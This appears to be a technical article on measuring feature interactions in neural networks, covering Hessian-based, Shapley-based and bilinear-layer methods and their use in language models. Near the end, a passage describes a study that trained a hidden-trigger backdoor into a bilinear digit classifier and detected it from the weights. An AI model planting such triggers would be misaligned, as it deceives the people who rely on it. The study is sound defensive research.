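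For the XOR network from earlier, x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives both inputs a score of zero at (1, 1), the same as at (0, 0). If we replace ReLU with a very sharp softplus, Integrated Hessians scores each input's own effect at (1, 1) as 0.35 and the interaction Γ₁₂ as −0.35, so the interaction cancels the increase each input would produce.

The size of Γᵢⱼ is harder to interpret. For x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, the second derivative is 1 and the double integral is ¼, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ each equal a quarter of the product. Janizek and colleagues interpret the other two quarters, Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂, as main effects, even though neither input has any effect when the other is at its baseline.

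A path may also never cross the kink. For example, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) has a mixed difference of −0.5, because the unit is on only at the corner (1, 0). Along the straight path, x₁ and x₂ are equal and the pre-activation stays at −0.5, so with a sharp softplus the interaction is practically zero. Averaging over many baselines from the training data, which Janizek and colleagues call Expected Hessians, uses paths that cross different kinks.

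Janizek and colleagues prove for a single unit that a smoother softplus needs fewer points along the path, and they report that fewer than 300 are generally enough. However, a smoother softplus changes the network more.

Replacing ReLU also makes the result depend on how the weights are scaled. As noted earlier, rescaling a ReLU unit by a factor c doesn't change the network's output. But after the replacement, the rescaled unit behaves like one with sharpness cβ, so two ReLU networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Janizek and colleagues object to NID because it, too, can give different scores to networks with the same outputs.

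### Smoothing the whole network

Torop and colleagues smooth the network's output instead of its units. They add normally distributed noise to the input and average the output over the noise. This average is a smooth function of the input even though the network isn't. They call the average's Hessian SmoothHess and use it to measure the interactions.

They can estimate it without any second derivatives. The smoothed output is an integral of the network's output times the density of the noise. To differentiate it twice, we can differentiate the network once and the density once. The network's gradient exists almost everywhere, and differentiating the normal density only multiplies it by δᵢ/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input. This gives

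Hᵢⱼ ≈ average over noise samples of (δᵢ/σ²) · ∂f/∂xⱼ at x + δ

Two inputs interact if the slope in xⱼ tends to be higher where noise has raised xᵢ. With finitely many samples, the estimates of Hᵢⱼ and Hⱼᵢ differ slightly, so Torop and colleagues average the two.

For a single ReLU unit, we can work out the answer exactly. The noise in the pre-activation is the weighted sum of the noise in the inputs, so it is normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Smoothing turns the unit's sudden change of slope into a gradual one that follows this distribution. If the pre-activation before the noise is a, then

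H₁₂ = w₁w₂ · (1/(σ‖w‖√(2π))) · e^(−a²/(2σ²‖w‖²))

If the weights are 2 and 1, a = 0 and σ = 1, then ‖w‖ = √5 and H₁₂ = 2/(√5 · 2.507) = 0.357. The table compares this with the Hessian of a softplus unit at the same point.

| Weights | Gaussian smoothing, σ = 1 | Softplus, sharpness 1 | Smaller weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.282 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.357 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.397 | 2.5 | 1 |
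| 10 and 10 | 2.82 | 25 | 10 |

When one weight is much larger than the other, ‖w‖ is nearly equal to it, so w₁w₂/‖w‖ is close to the smaller weight. Gaussian smoothing therefore matches NID's minimum rule, while the softplus Hessian follows the product of the weights. The two measures differ because the noise has a fixed width in the inputs, whereas the bend in softplus has a fixed width in the pre-activation.

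SmoothHess also accounts for the bias and the other inputs, which the minimum leaves out. Adding a third input with a weight of 10 reduces the measured interaction between two inputs with weights of 1 from 0.282 to 0.040.

The noise level determines which kinks count. The next table gives H₁₂ for weights of 2 and 1 at different distances from the kink.

| Noise σ | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
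| 0.1 | 3.57 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.323 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.0357 | 0.0356 | 0.0348 |

With little noise, the result is large at the kink and almost zero elsewhere, while a lot of noise makes it small but nearly the same at all three points. Torop and colleagues suggest a σ of about r/√d to describe a network within a radius r of an input vector with d entries, because most noisy samples then lie about r from the input.

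The first test of SmoothHess used a network trained to memorise K·x₁x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the centre, where the quadrants meet, the average interaction is 2.5. SmoothHess gave values close to this except at very low noise, while the softplus Hessian did so only for a narrow range of softplus sharpness.

They then used each method's gradient and Hessian to approximate image classifiers by a quadratic function near a given image. SmoothHess had the smallest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius. For the predicted class of small colour photographs, at a radius of 0.25, its mean squared error was 0.00098, compared with 0.0021 for softplus. A linear approximation based on smoothed gradients alone had an error of 0.013, so the interactions matter even close to the image. These results show that SmoothHess describes the function well near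 the image, but they don't test whether it ranks known interactions correctly. The quadratic also includes each input's own curvature, as well as the interactions between inputs.

### Groups of interacting pixels

The full Hessian for a photograph of the usual size has about ten billion entries, so *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) computes only the rows it needs. It starts each set of pixels with the one that has the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region outlined by a separate segmentation model. It adds pixels whose Hessian entry with the starting pixel exceeds a threshold, then continues from the pixel that interacts most strongly. Each set stops growing at 2,000 or 3,000 features, depending on the dataset, and there are usually five sets per image. *H-Sets* replaces ReLU with a smooth function other than softplus, because softplus gave noisy interactions.

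To test the sets, Mehrotra and colleagues score the importance of each set, replace the most important pixels, and measure how much the classifier's accuracy drops. A larger drop means that the explanation highlights pixels the classifier relies on.

| Method | General photographs, four classifiers | Birds, four classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.06 to 0.30 | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Archipelago | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.55 |
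| H-Sets | 0.26 to 0.38 | 0.60 to 0.65 |

H-Sets does best on every classifier, but on the bird photographs it is only slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients, which scores pixels separately. The Hessian may not be the main reason H-Sets does better. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the result for one classifier stayed between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend. But choosing the starting pixel at random lowered the result for every classifier, in one case from 0.26 to 0.17.

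The sets are also not necessarily high-order interactions. Mehrotra and colleagues build them by merging pairs, and inputs can interact in pairs without interacting jointly. The method leaves out pixels that interact negatively with the starting pixel, because it keeps only entries above a positive threshold.

### Mixed differences and Shapley scores

Mixed differences work on any network, including one with ReLU, and need only its outputs. The difficulty is what to do with the other inputs. Suppose that each input is either present, with its actual value, or absent, with its baseline value. For a pair of inputs, any set S of the others can be present, and this set is the pair's context. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, the mixed difference in that context is

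Δ(S) = v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index comes from game theory, where it measures how much two players gain by cooperating. It averages Δ(S) over all contexts of each size, then averages the results over the sizes. For the function x₁x₂x₃, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, the mixed difference of x₁ and x₂ is 0 if x₃ is absent and 1 if it is present, so the index is ½.

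Computing the index exactly takes an output for every combination of present and absent inputs. With 40 inputs, this is about a trillion outputs, so in practice one has to sample contexts. ArchDetect, by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, uses only two contexts, one with all the other inputs present and one with all of them absent. It squares the mixed difference in each and averages the two squares. Many pairs share outputs, so testing every pair among 40 inputs takes only 1,642 outputs. ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs into larger sets, so for x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ it would report a single group containing all three inputs.

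Two contexts are enough if no interaction requires some of the other inputs to be present and others absent. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu assume this for interactions among more than three inputs, arguing that a blank word or black patch has no special meaning. They tested the assumption on a language model and an image classifier by adding further contexts one at a time, and found that the list of top pairs soon stabilised. The assumption fails for x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄) with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0. Here x₁ and x₂ interact only if x₃ is present and x₄ is absent, so ArchDetect misses the pair.

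The Shapley index would find that pair but can miss others, because it averages the differences without squaring them. In x₁x₂(2x₃ − 1), the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is −1 when x₃ = 0 and 1 when x₃ = 1, so the index is zero. ArchDetect gives the pair a score of 1.

### Small, middling and large contexts

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* uses the same mixed differences to study how much context trained networks need. I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) is the average of Δ(S) over all contexts S with exactly m inputs. The paper calls m the order, but the interaction is always between two inputs, whatever the size of the context. To compare the sizes of interactions at different orders, the paper averages the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over pairs and data points, then divides by the mean of those averages over all m to get J⁽ᵐ⁾.

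J⁽ᵐ⁾ was typically high when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the inputs were present, and much lower when about half were present. This U shape occurred in image classifiers, language models, networks for three-dimensional shapes and networks for tabular data. It appeared by the tenth round of training and remained until the end.

Their explanation is that middling contexts vary the most. With ten inputs, a pair has one context of size 0, 70 of size 4 and one of size 8. If different contexts push the weights in unrelated directions during training, the pushes largely cancel when there are many contexts. Under that assumption, the study proves that the training signal for a given m is proportional to

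(n − m − 1)/√(number of contexts of size m)

where n is the number of inputs. The resulting curve matches the measurements, but only after the researchers replace n with a much smaller effective number of inputs.

The measure itself is also biased towards a U shape, because I⁽ᵐ⁾ averages over contexts before J⁽ᵐ⁾ takes the absolute value. If we drew the output for every combination of present and absent inputs independently at random, the mixed differences would be equally large in contexts of every size. But with ten inputs, the average over the 70 middle-sized contexts would typically be only about 12% as large as a single difference. A low J⁽ᵐ⁾ for middle-sized contexts therefore shows that a pair's interaction is inconsistent across them, though the interaction in each context could still be strong.

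J⁽ᵐ⁾ seems to measure something that matters for performance. Networks trained to rely on small contexts generalised better and were more robust to adversarial changes to their inputs, while networks trained to rely on large contexts fitted the training data better.

### Baselines, data and cost

A baseline can hide interactions. If an input already has its baseline value, changing it to the baseline does nothing, so its interactions are zero in Integrated Hessians, ArchDetect and the Shapley index. For example, if the baseline is a black image, these methods give every black pixel an interaction of zero with every other pixel. In the 2021 version of their paper, Janizek and colleagues note that almost every method of this kind depends on a baseline, including some whose descriptions don't mention one.

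Mixing actual and baseline values can also produce inputs unlike any in the data. If we compare a house in San Francisco with one in Los Angeles, the corner of the rectangle with San Francisco's longitude and Los Angeles's latitude is in the Pacific. The mixed difference then depends on the network's predicted price for a house there, which the training data doesn't constrain. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) lists false interactions from such unrealistic inputs as a problem for future work. The noise in SmoothHess can also produce unrealistic inputs if σ is large, because it changes every input independently.

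| Method | Main calculation | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| H statistic | About N² outputs per pair, for N data points | The data |
| Integrated Hessians | Up to about 300 Hessians per input vector | Baseline and sharpness |
| SmoothHess | One gradient per noise sample | Noise level |
| ArchDetect | p² + p + 2 outputs per input vector, for p inputs | Baseline |
| Shapley index, exact | 2ᵖ outputs per input vector | Baseline |

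The number of noise samples required by Torop and colleagues' error bound for SmoothHess grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 input vectors. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives when there were few inputs, but it scaled better as the number of inputs grew, because graphics processors can calculate the entries of a Hessian in parallel. They estimated that even a sampled version of the Shapley index would take 1,000 hours with 500 inputs.

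### Direct comparisons with weights

NID needs much less computation than these methods, but it has been less accurate in direct comparisons. Janizek and colleagues trained networks on two functions of five inputs in which all ten pairs interacted, with strengths from 1 to 10. One function was a sum of products, and the other was a sum of maxima and minima. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true interactions. The overall ranking uses absolute scores averaged over the data, while the ranking by data point compares the scores with each pair's contribution at that point.

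| Method | Products, overall | Maxima and minima, overall | Products, by data point | Maxima and minima, by data point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley index | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the data point | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.008 | −0.086 |
| NID | 0.855 | 0.878 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The ordinary Hessian ranked interactions overall as well as the more elaborate methods did, but it fails at individual points. For example, the mixed second derivative of 10x₁x₂ is 10 everywhere, while the product's contribution varies with the inputs. The networks used tanh, which is smooth, and this may have put NID at a disadvantage because its minimum rule suits ReLU better.

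A second test used ReLU networks trained on sums of 20 interactions. Janizek and colleagues replaced the interactions that each method ranked highest with noise, retrained the network, and measured how quickly the error rose. The error rose faster with Integrated Hessians than with NID for all five types of interaction they tried. But the test favoured Integrated Hessians, because the interactions removed could vary between data points for Integrated Hessians but not for NID. Gao and Sun's comparison avoids this problem by using one overall ranking per method, and Integrated Hessians still found far more of the true pairs than NID.

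Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu report the largest gap, but their test is weak evidence about reading interactions from weights. On three of their four functions, ArchDetect had an AUC of 1 and NID was close to chance, at 0.48 to 0.56. These functions contain terms that change only when 20 inputs all have particular values, which happens for about one in a million random settings of two-valued inputs. ArchDetect directly checks the two settings that matter. NID needs a trained network, and these terms would almost never change in training data made of random settings. On the fourth function, a sum of products, NID's AUC was 0.94.

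One can also use NID to shortlist pairs and mixed differences to check them. In the earlier four-input network, the top pair, {3, 4}, is false because the output doesn't depend on x₃. Every mixed difference for that pair is therefore zero, and a few random points would be enough to cast doubt on it. For a network with 59,340 pairs, checking the top 100 at 1,000 settings each takes at most 400,000 outputs, compared with about 237 million for all the pairs.

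## Can a layer's interactions be written out exactly?

If a layer multiplies weighted sums together instead of applying an activation function, its weights give every interaction exactly. A bilinear layer works this way. It has two weight matrices, W and V, and computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If w and v are a unit's rows in the two matrices, the unit's value is (w·x)(v·x). A third matrix then combines the units into outputs, as in an ordinary network. Many current language models use a close relative, the gated linear unit (Wx) ⊙ φ(Vx), and a bilinear layer is the same thing without φ.

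With two inputs, the unit expands to

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂) = w₁v₁x₁² + (w₁v₂ + w₂v₁)x₁x₂ + w₂v₂x₂²

The squared terms are main effects, so the middle term contains the whole interaction. With more inputs, the coefficient for each pair i and j is wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ. The mixed difference is this coefficient times the two step sizes, wherever the inputs start and whatever values the other inputs have, so we don't need to choose test points, a baseline or a noise level.

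For example, take

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

Both inputs enter both sums, but they don't interact, because the weights give a coefficient of 1·(−1) + 1·1 = 0. Changing the −1 to 1 makes the unit (x₁ + x₂)² and the coefficient 2. The two units have the same absolute weights, so scores based on absolute weights, such as NID's and PID's, cannot distinguish them. Keeping the signs doesn't solve this in a ReLU network, because paths cancel only when the right units are on. Bilinear units don't switch on and off, so their signs are reliable.

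The same holds for a whole layer. We multiply each unit's coefficient by its outgoing weight and sum the results, which also accounts for cancellation between units. Biases add only main effects and a constant.

### One matrix for each output

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, which the ICLR conference published in 2025, collect a unit's coefficients in an interaction matrix B. Its entries are

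Bᵢⱼ = ½(wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ)

and the unit's value is xᵀBx. The formula averages two products because wᵢvⱼ and wⱼvᵢ both multiply xᵢxⱼ, so only their sum affects the output. Without this averaging, the matrix for (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) would have the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), which wrongly suggests an interaction. With it, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, −1).

Averaging also makes the matrix unique. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) explains that two bilinear layers compute the same function if and only if their averaged coefficients match, whether or not their weights do. For example, we could also build x₁² − x₂² from two units, one for each square, and get the same matrix. PID, by contrast, can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

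The matrices for all the outputs form a third-order tensor, with one index for the output and two for the inputs. To study a combination of outputs, such as the score for "3" minus the score for "8", we take the same combination of their matrices, which gives a single interaction matrix Q for that output direction.

An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels, too many to read one by one. Pearce and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvectors of Q. These are patterns q₁, q₂ and so on, at right angles to one another, for which

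xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

Each term measures how well the input matches a pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by the pattern's eigenvalue λ. There are no products of different patterns. For x₁x₂, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If we keep only the terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, we get the best approximation to Q with that number of patterns.

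This example also shows that interactions depend on what we count as an input. In x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ interact, but if we treat their sum and difference as the inputs, those don't. In a bilinear layer, we can calculate the interactions for any inputs we choose. If x is a sum of features, z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, where each f is a direction and each z is its strength, then the coefficient of z₁z₂ is 2f₁ᵀQf₂. An ordinary layer has no such formula, because φ acts on each unit separately.

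### Patterns in a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues first trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits. The matrix for each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the two patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit.

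The top pattern for a digit was also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In their earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues kept only ten of 300 patterns per digit, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The patterns can reveal overfitting. In a classifier trained without regularisation, some patterns gave large weights to rarely used pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues built a mask from one of these patterns and added it to the edges of test images. The mask caused more errors than randomly shuffled versions of it, so the classifier did rely on those pixels.

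A single pattern can still be misleading. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activated one of the top positive patterns for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative pattern detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image and probably cancels this effect.

The clearest test used a classifier with a known labelling rule, taken from a public challenge. An image counts as "true" if it closely resembles either one particular image of a 1 or that image's negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on this task and computed the patterns for "true" minus "false". They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose pattern matched the target image. This one pattern expresses the whole rule because the formula squares the match, which gives both the target and its negative a high score.

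The bilinear analysis needed only the weights, while earlier solvers of the challenge needed the training data, a hint and several methods. However, those solvers had to explain a network they were given, of a different type that the bilinear analysis can't handle.

### Negation in a small language model

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues read the interactions between words that make a single-layer language model predict a quotation mark. The model's bilinear layer receives the current word directly, and earlier words through attention, the part of the model that moves information between positions in the text. For one component of the attention, 99 of the top 100 interactions paired an earlier verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon.

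In a deeper model, a layer's inputs are activations from the layers below, and single activations rarely have a clear meaning. Pearce and colleagues therefore computed the interactions between features instead, using a six-layer model trained on children's stories. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

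One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its largest interactions are between input features that detect negation and input features that make negative words such as "bad" more likely. Neither group has much effect without the other, so the layer works roughly like a logical "and". If the context makes "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the model shifts towards "good".

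This feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal and opposite, like those of x₁x₂, as we would expect if the layer multiplies negation by sentiment. Sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel. Adding negation activates the one with the positive eigenvalue more strongly.

The two patterns alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature is active. The higher correlation corresponds to 58% of the variance, so the remaining patterns matter too. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. But when they tested many features in three language models with up to 335 million parameters, two patterns gave a correlation above 0.75 for most active features.

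These results depend on the dictionary as well as the layer's weights. When Pearce and colleagues trained one autoencoder 16 times longer, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The interactions between features are exact for a given dictionary, but the dictionary is learned from data, and a poor one can make a simple layer look complicated.

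### The cost in accuracy

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as commonly used gated layers. Pearce and colleagues compared three versions of their six-layer language model by their loss, which is lower when predictions are better.

| Training | Bilinear | Gated with ReLU | Gated with Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

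Swish is SiLU with adjustable sharpness. The Swish model needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but each training step took longer, so with equal training time the difference almost disappeared.

The result also holds for larger models. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models of about 500 million parameters and found bilinear and Swish-gated layers "basically the same". With polynomial attention as well, the model needed about 4% more data. Allowing for flaws in the comparison, Riggs estimates that polynomial attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention. In smaller models, the polynomial versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for standard attention.

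The loss of accuracy from using bilinear layers can be larger on images. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) reports accuracies of 84.6% for bilinear layers and 86.8% for Swish-gated layers on photographs of clothing. A layer gated with the paper's new activation function reaches 86.2%, and its most important eigenvectors closely resemble those of a bilinear layer. But any nonlinear φ in the gate makes the interaction matrix an approximation again.

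It may be possible to convert existing models. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually reduced the sharpness of its Swish gates to zero, which makes Swish a straight line. After further training on 400 million tokens (words or parts of words), its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its Swish gates. The original training had used 3 trillion tokens.

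### Several bilinear layers

Each bilinear layer doubles the highest possible order of interaction, just as a square activation function does, so three layers allow interactions among up to eight inputs. With 256 inputs, a polynomial of degree 8 has over 500 trillion possible terms. The weights still determine every coefficient, but there are too many coefficients to list.

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues work backwards from the output. They find the patterns for the last layer, treat each one as an output direction for the layer below, and repeat. With 300 patterns per layer, two layers produce up to 90,000 patterns per digit.

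*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth with an algorithm that works on one layer at a time and never writes out the full polynomial. In each layer, the algorithm keeps the directions that contribute most to the whole network's coefficients and removes the rest. In a three-layer network that read house numbers from photographs with about 85% accuracy, it could remove about 70% of the directions without reducing accuracy.

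The simplified network was also closer to linear than its depth suggests. Each layer received a constant input of 1 alongside the others, and multiplying by a constant creates no interaction. In the first two layers, products with this constant made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. Most of the network's interactions therefore seem to arise in the last layer. With one to four layers, the bilinear networks were again less accurate than ReLU networks, by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

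Most large models are not bilinear, so these exact methods do not apply to them. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes interpretability as the least developed use of tensors apart from tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) studies an ordinary large model, Qwen 3.5, by training a separate bilinear network to summarise its activations. It finds quadratic features for concepts such as years. These features describe which activations occur together, but not how the model's own layers make its inputs interact.

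### The closest quadratic to an ordinary layer

For a layer with an ordinary activation function, we can instead find the quadratic closest to it. Belrose and Rigg do this by minimising the mean squared error over normally distributed inputs. We did the same in an earlier section for one ReLU unit, with inputs spread evenly over a square. With normal inputs, the calculation works for any activation function φ.

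Take the unit φ(a) with a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal (mean 0 and variance 1). As on the square, we can fit the coefficient of x₁x₂ separately from the quadratic's other terms. Since x₁²x₂² averages to 1, the coefficient is

c = average of φ(a)·x₁x₂

To simplify this, we can use Stein's lemma, which states that for a standard normal x and a function h,

average of x·h(x) = average of h′(x)

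It follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the normal density is −x times the density. Applying it to x₁, with h equal to x₂φ(a), gives

c = w₁ · average of x₂φ′(a)

Applying it again, this time to x₂, gives

c = w₁w₂ · average of φ″(a)

This is the formula for small changes, w₁w₂φ″, averaged over the inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, we multiply each unit's c by its outgoing weight and add up the results.

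The formula also works for ReLU if we treat φ″ as a spike at the kink. The average of φ″(a) is then the probability density of the pre-activation at zero, and c equals the SmoothHess interaction at x = 0 with a noise level of 1. Like SmoothHess, c accounts for biases, signs and the unit's other inputs. The two coefficients correctly cancel in ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), which NID scores as 2.

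Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU units. This is the network mentioned earlier, whose closest quadratic explained over 95% of the variance at the end of training.

They also fitted linear and quadratic functions to the network at different stages of training. Between about 500 and 4,000 steps, the share of variance that the linear fit left unexplained rose sharply, while the share for the quadratic fit hardly changed. The network was therefore learning quadratic structure that a linear function cannot express. This structure may not all be interaction, because the quadratic also includes the square of each pixel.

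Belrose and Rigg calculated these quadratics partly by formula and partly by gradient descent, despite the title of their paper, *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*. An image of 784 pixels gives 307,720 squares and products, and solving for their coefficients generally requires a matrix with about 95 billion entries. With independent standard normal inputs, this matrix is diagonal and the solution is easy to calculate. But Belrose and Rigg wanted inputs that resembled digits, so they used a mixture of normal distributions, one for each digit, with that digit's mean and covariance. They started from the solution for standard normal inputs and improved it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. The problem has a single best solution, so the result should be close to it, though they mention visible noise in the measurements.

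There are also formulas for gated linear units, so the method could apply to the layers in current language models. However, the method covers only one layer at a time. After the first layer of a deep network, the activations are no longer normally distributed, even if the inputs are.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, deal with this by tracking how far each layer's activations depart from a normal distribution. In ReLU networks with four hidden layers, their estimates of the average output were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. But these networks had random weights, the method gets worse with depth, and it estimates the average output rather than interactions.

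### What a good fit can miss

The closest quadratic depends on the assumed inputs. For example, ReLU(5x₁ + 5x₂ + 10) is always on when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so they don't interact there. With standard normal inputs, the unit is off about 8% of the time and c is 0.52. Both answers are correct for their assumed inputs, but the second is misleading if the real inputs always stay between −1 and 1.

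A fit can also explain almost all the variance but still miss something important. Suppose a network's output normally has a variance of 1, but one input in 10,000 triggers a mechanism that adds 10 to the output. The mechanism adds only about 0.01 to the variance, so a quadratic that misses it can still explain 99% of the variance. Higher-degree polynomials might capture it, but for 784 pixels a cubic would add over 80 million terms per output.

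The coefficients of a bilinear network describe it without approximation error, so even rare behaviour must appear in them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether it can be detected there. They trained a bilinear network to classify house numbers, then continued training to add a backdoor, labelling any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of marked images, while accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81%.

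They then compared versions of the network from before and after the attack. They measured change as the average similarity between versions that were both from before or both from after the attack, minus the average similarity between versions from before and versions from after.

| What they compared | Change |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Polynomial coefficients | 0.24 |
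| Polynomial coefficients for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on marked images | 0.62 |

The coefficients revealed the attack and the affected digit without any marked images. Comparing outputs on marked images gave a stronger signal, but this requires knowing the trigger. Comparing coefficients requires a version of the network from before the attack and does not identify the pixel interactions that detect the diamond.

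## Can interactions be read from the weights of a language model?

We can read from a language model's weights which of its internal features could interact, but how strongly they interact depends on the text. In the networks discussed so far, each input always represents the same quantity, such as latitude. A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. A single entry in this vector usually has no clear meaning, so we would learn little from a high NID score for entries 3 and 17.

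The vectors then pass through many layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which are ordinary networks with one hidden layer, process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream.

As in the bilinear language model, we therefore look for interactions between features, which here are directions in the residual stream. If a token's vector x is again a sum of features, z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, then a hidden unit with incoming weights w has the pre-activation

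w·x + b = z₁(w·f₁) + z₂(w·f₂) + … + b

The features act as the unit's inputs, with the products w·f as their weights, so the formulas for a single hidden unit still apply.

The gated units in many current models combine two weighted sums, g and u:

h = φ(g)·u

If gᵢ and uᵢ are feature i's weights into the two sums, differentiating twice gives

∂²h/∂z₁∂z₂ = φ″(g)·g₁g₂·u + φ′(g)·(g₁u₂ + g₂u₁)

The first term comes from the curvature of φ, as in an ordinary unit. The second term remains even where φ is straight. For example, if feature 1 enters only g and feature 2 enters only u, the unit computes φ(z₁)·z₂, so the features interact. NID's minimum rule would give this pair a score of zero if we applied it to either sum alone.

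### Attention and normalisation also create interactions

An attention head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key and a value vector for each token up to that point. The dot product of the query with a key is that token's score. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1,

weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

and the head's output is the average of the values with these weights. Even without softmax, the head would multiply a query, a key and a value, so it could create interactions of order 3 with no activation function at all.

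Softmax adds further interactions because its weights sum to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others. Suppose three tokens all have scores of 0, and their values are 1, 0 and 0. The output is the weighted average of the values, which is 1/3. Raising the first score to ln 4 makes the output 2/3, raising the second instead makes it 1/6, and raising both makes it 4/9. The mixed difference is 4/9 − 2/3 − 1/6 + 1/3 = −1/18. This isn't zero, so the first two tokens interact, even though the second token's value is 0.

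The scores are easier to analyse than the weights because they are products of two linear functions, as in a bilinear layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) splits each token's activations into the average for its position and the features specific to that token. The score then has four parts:

- a constant for each pair of positions, which shows whether the head favours recent tokens
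- a part that depends only on the key token, which shows what the head favours whatever the current token is
- a part that depends only on the query token
- a part that depends on both tokens

The third part is nearly the same for every key, and softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores, so it has little effect. The fourth part is the interaction in the score. For a query feature with direction d₁ and a key feature with direction d₂, its coefficient is

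(W_Q d₁)·(W_K d₂)

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that compute queries and keys. We can calculate this for every pair of features without running the model. In the paper's example, among the features active at two positions in a text, one pair had a much larger coefficient than any other. This is encouraging, but it is one head on one text.

Computing a head's output from its attention scores also requires the softmax denominator, which depends on the whole text. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small whose denominators are nearly constant for a given kind of text, because the heads spread their attention widely and their scores depend only weakly on content. Gibson measured the denominators on a single calibration text and could then approximate the heads' combined output by a linear summary of the surrounding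 words. Using the weights and this one text, Gibson found hundreds of neurons (hidden units of the MLP layers) that respond to context.

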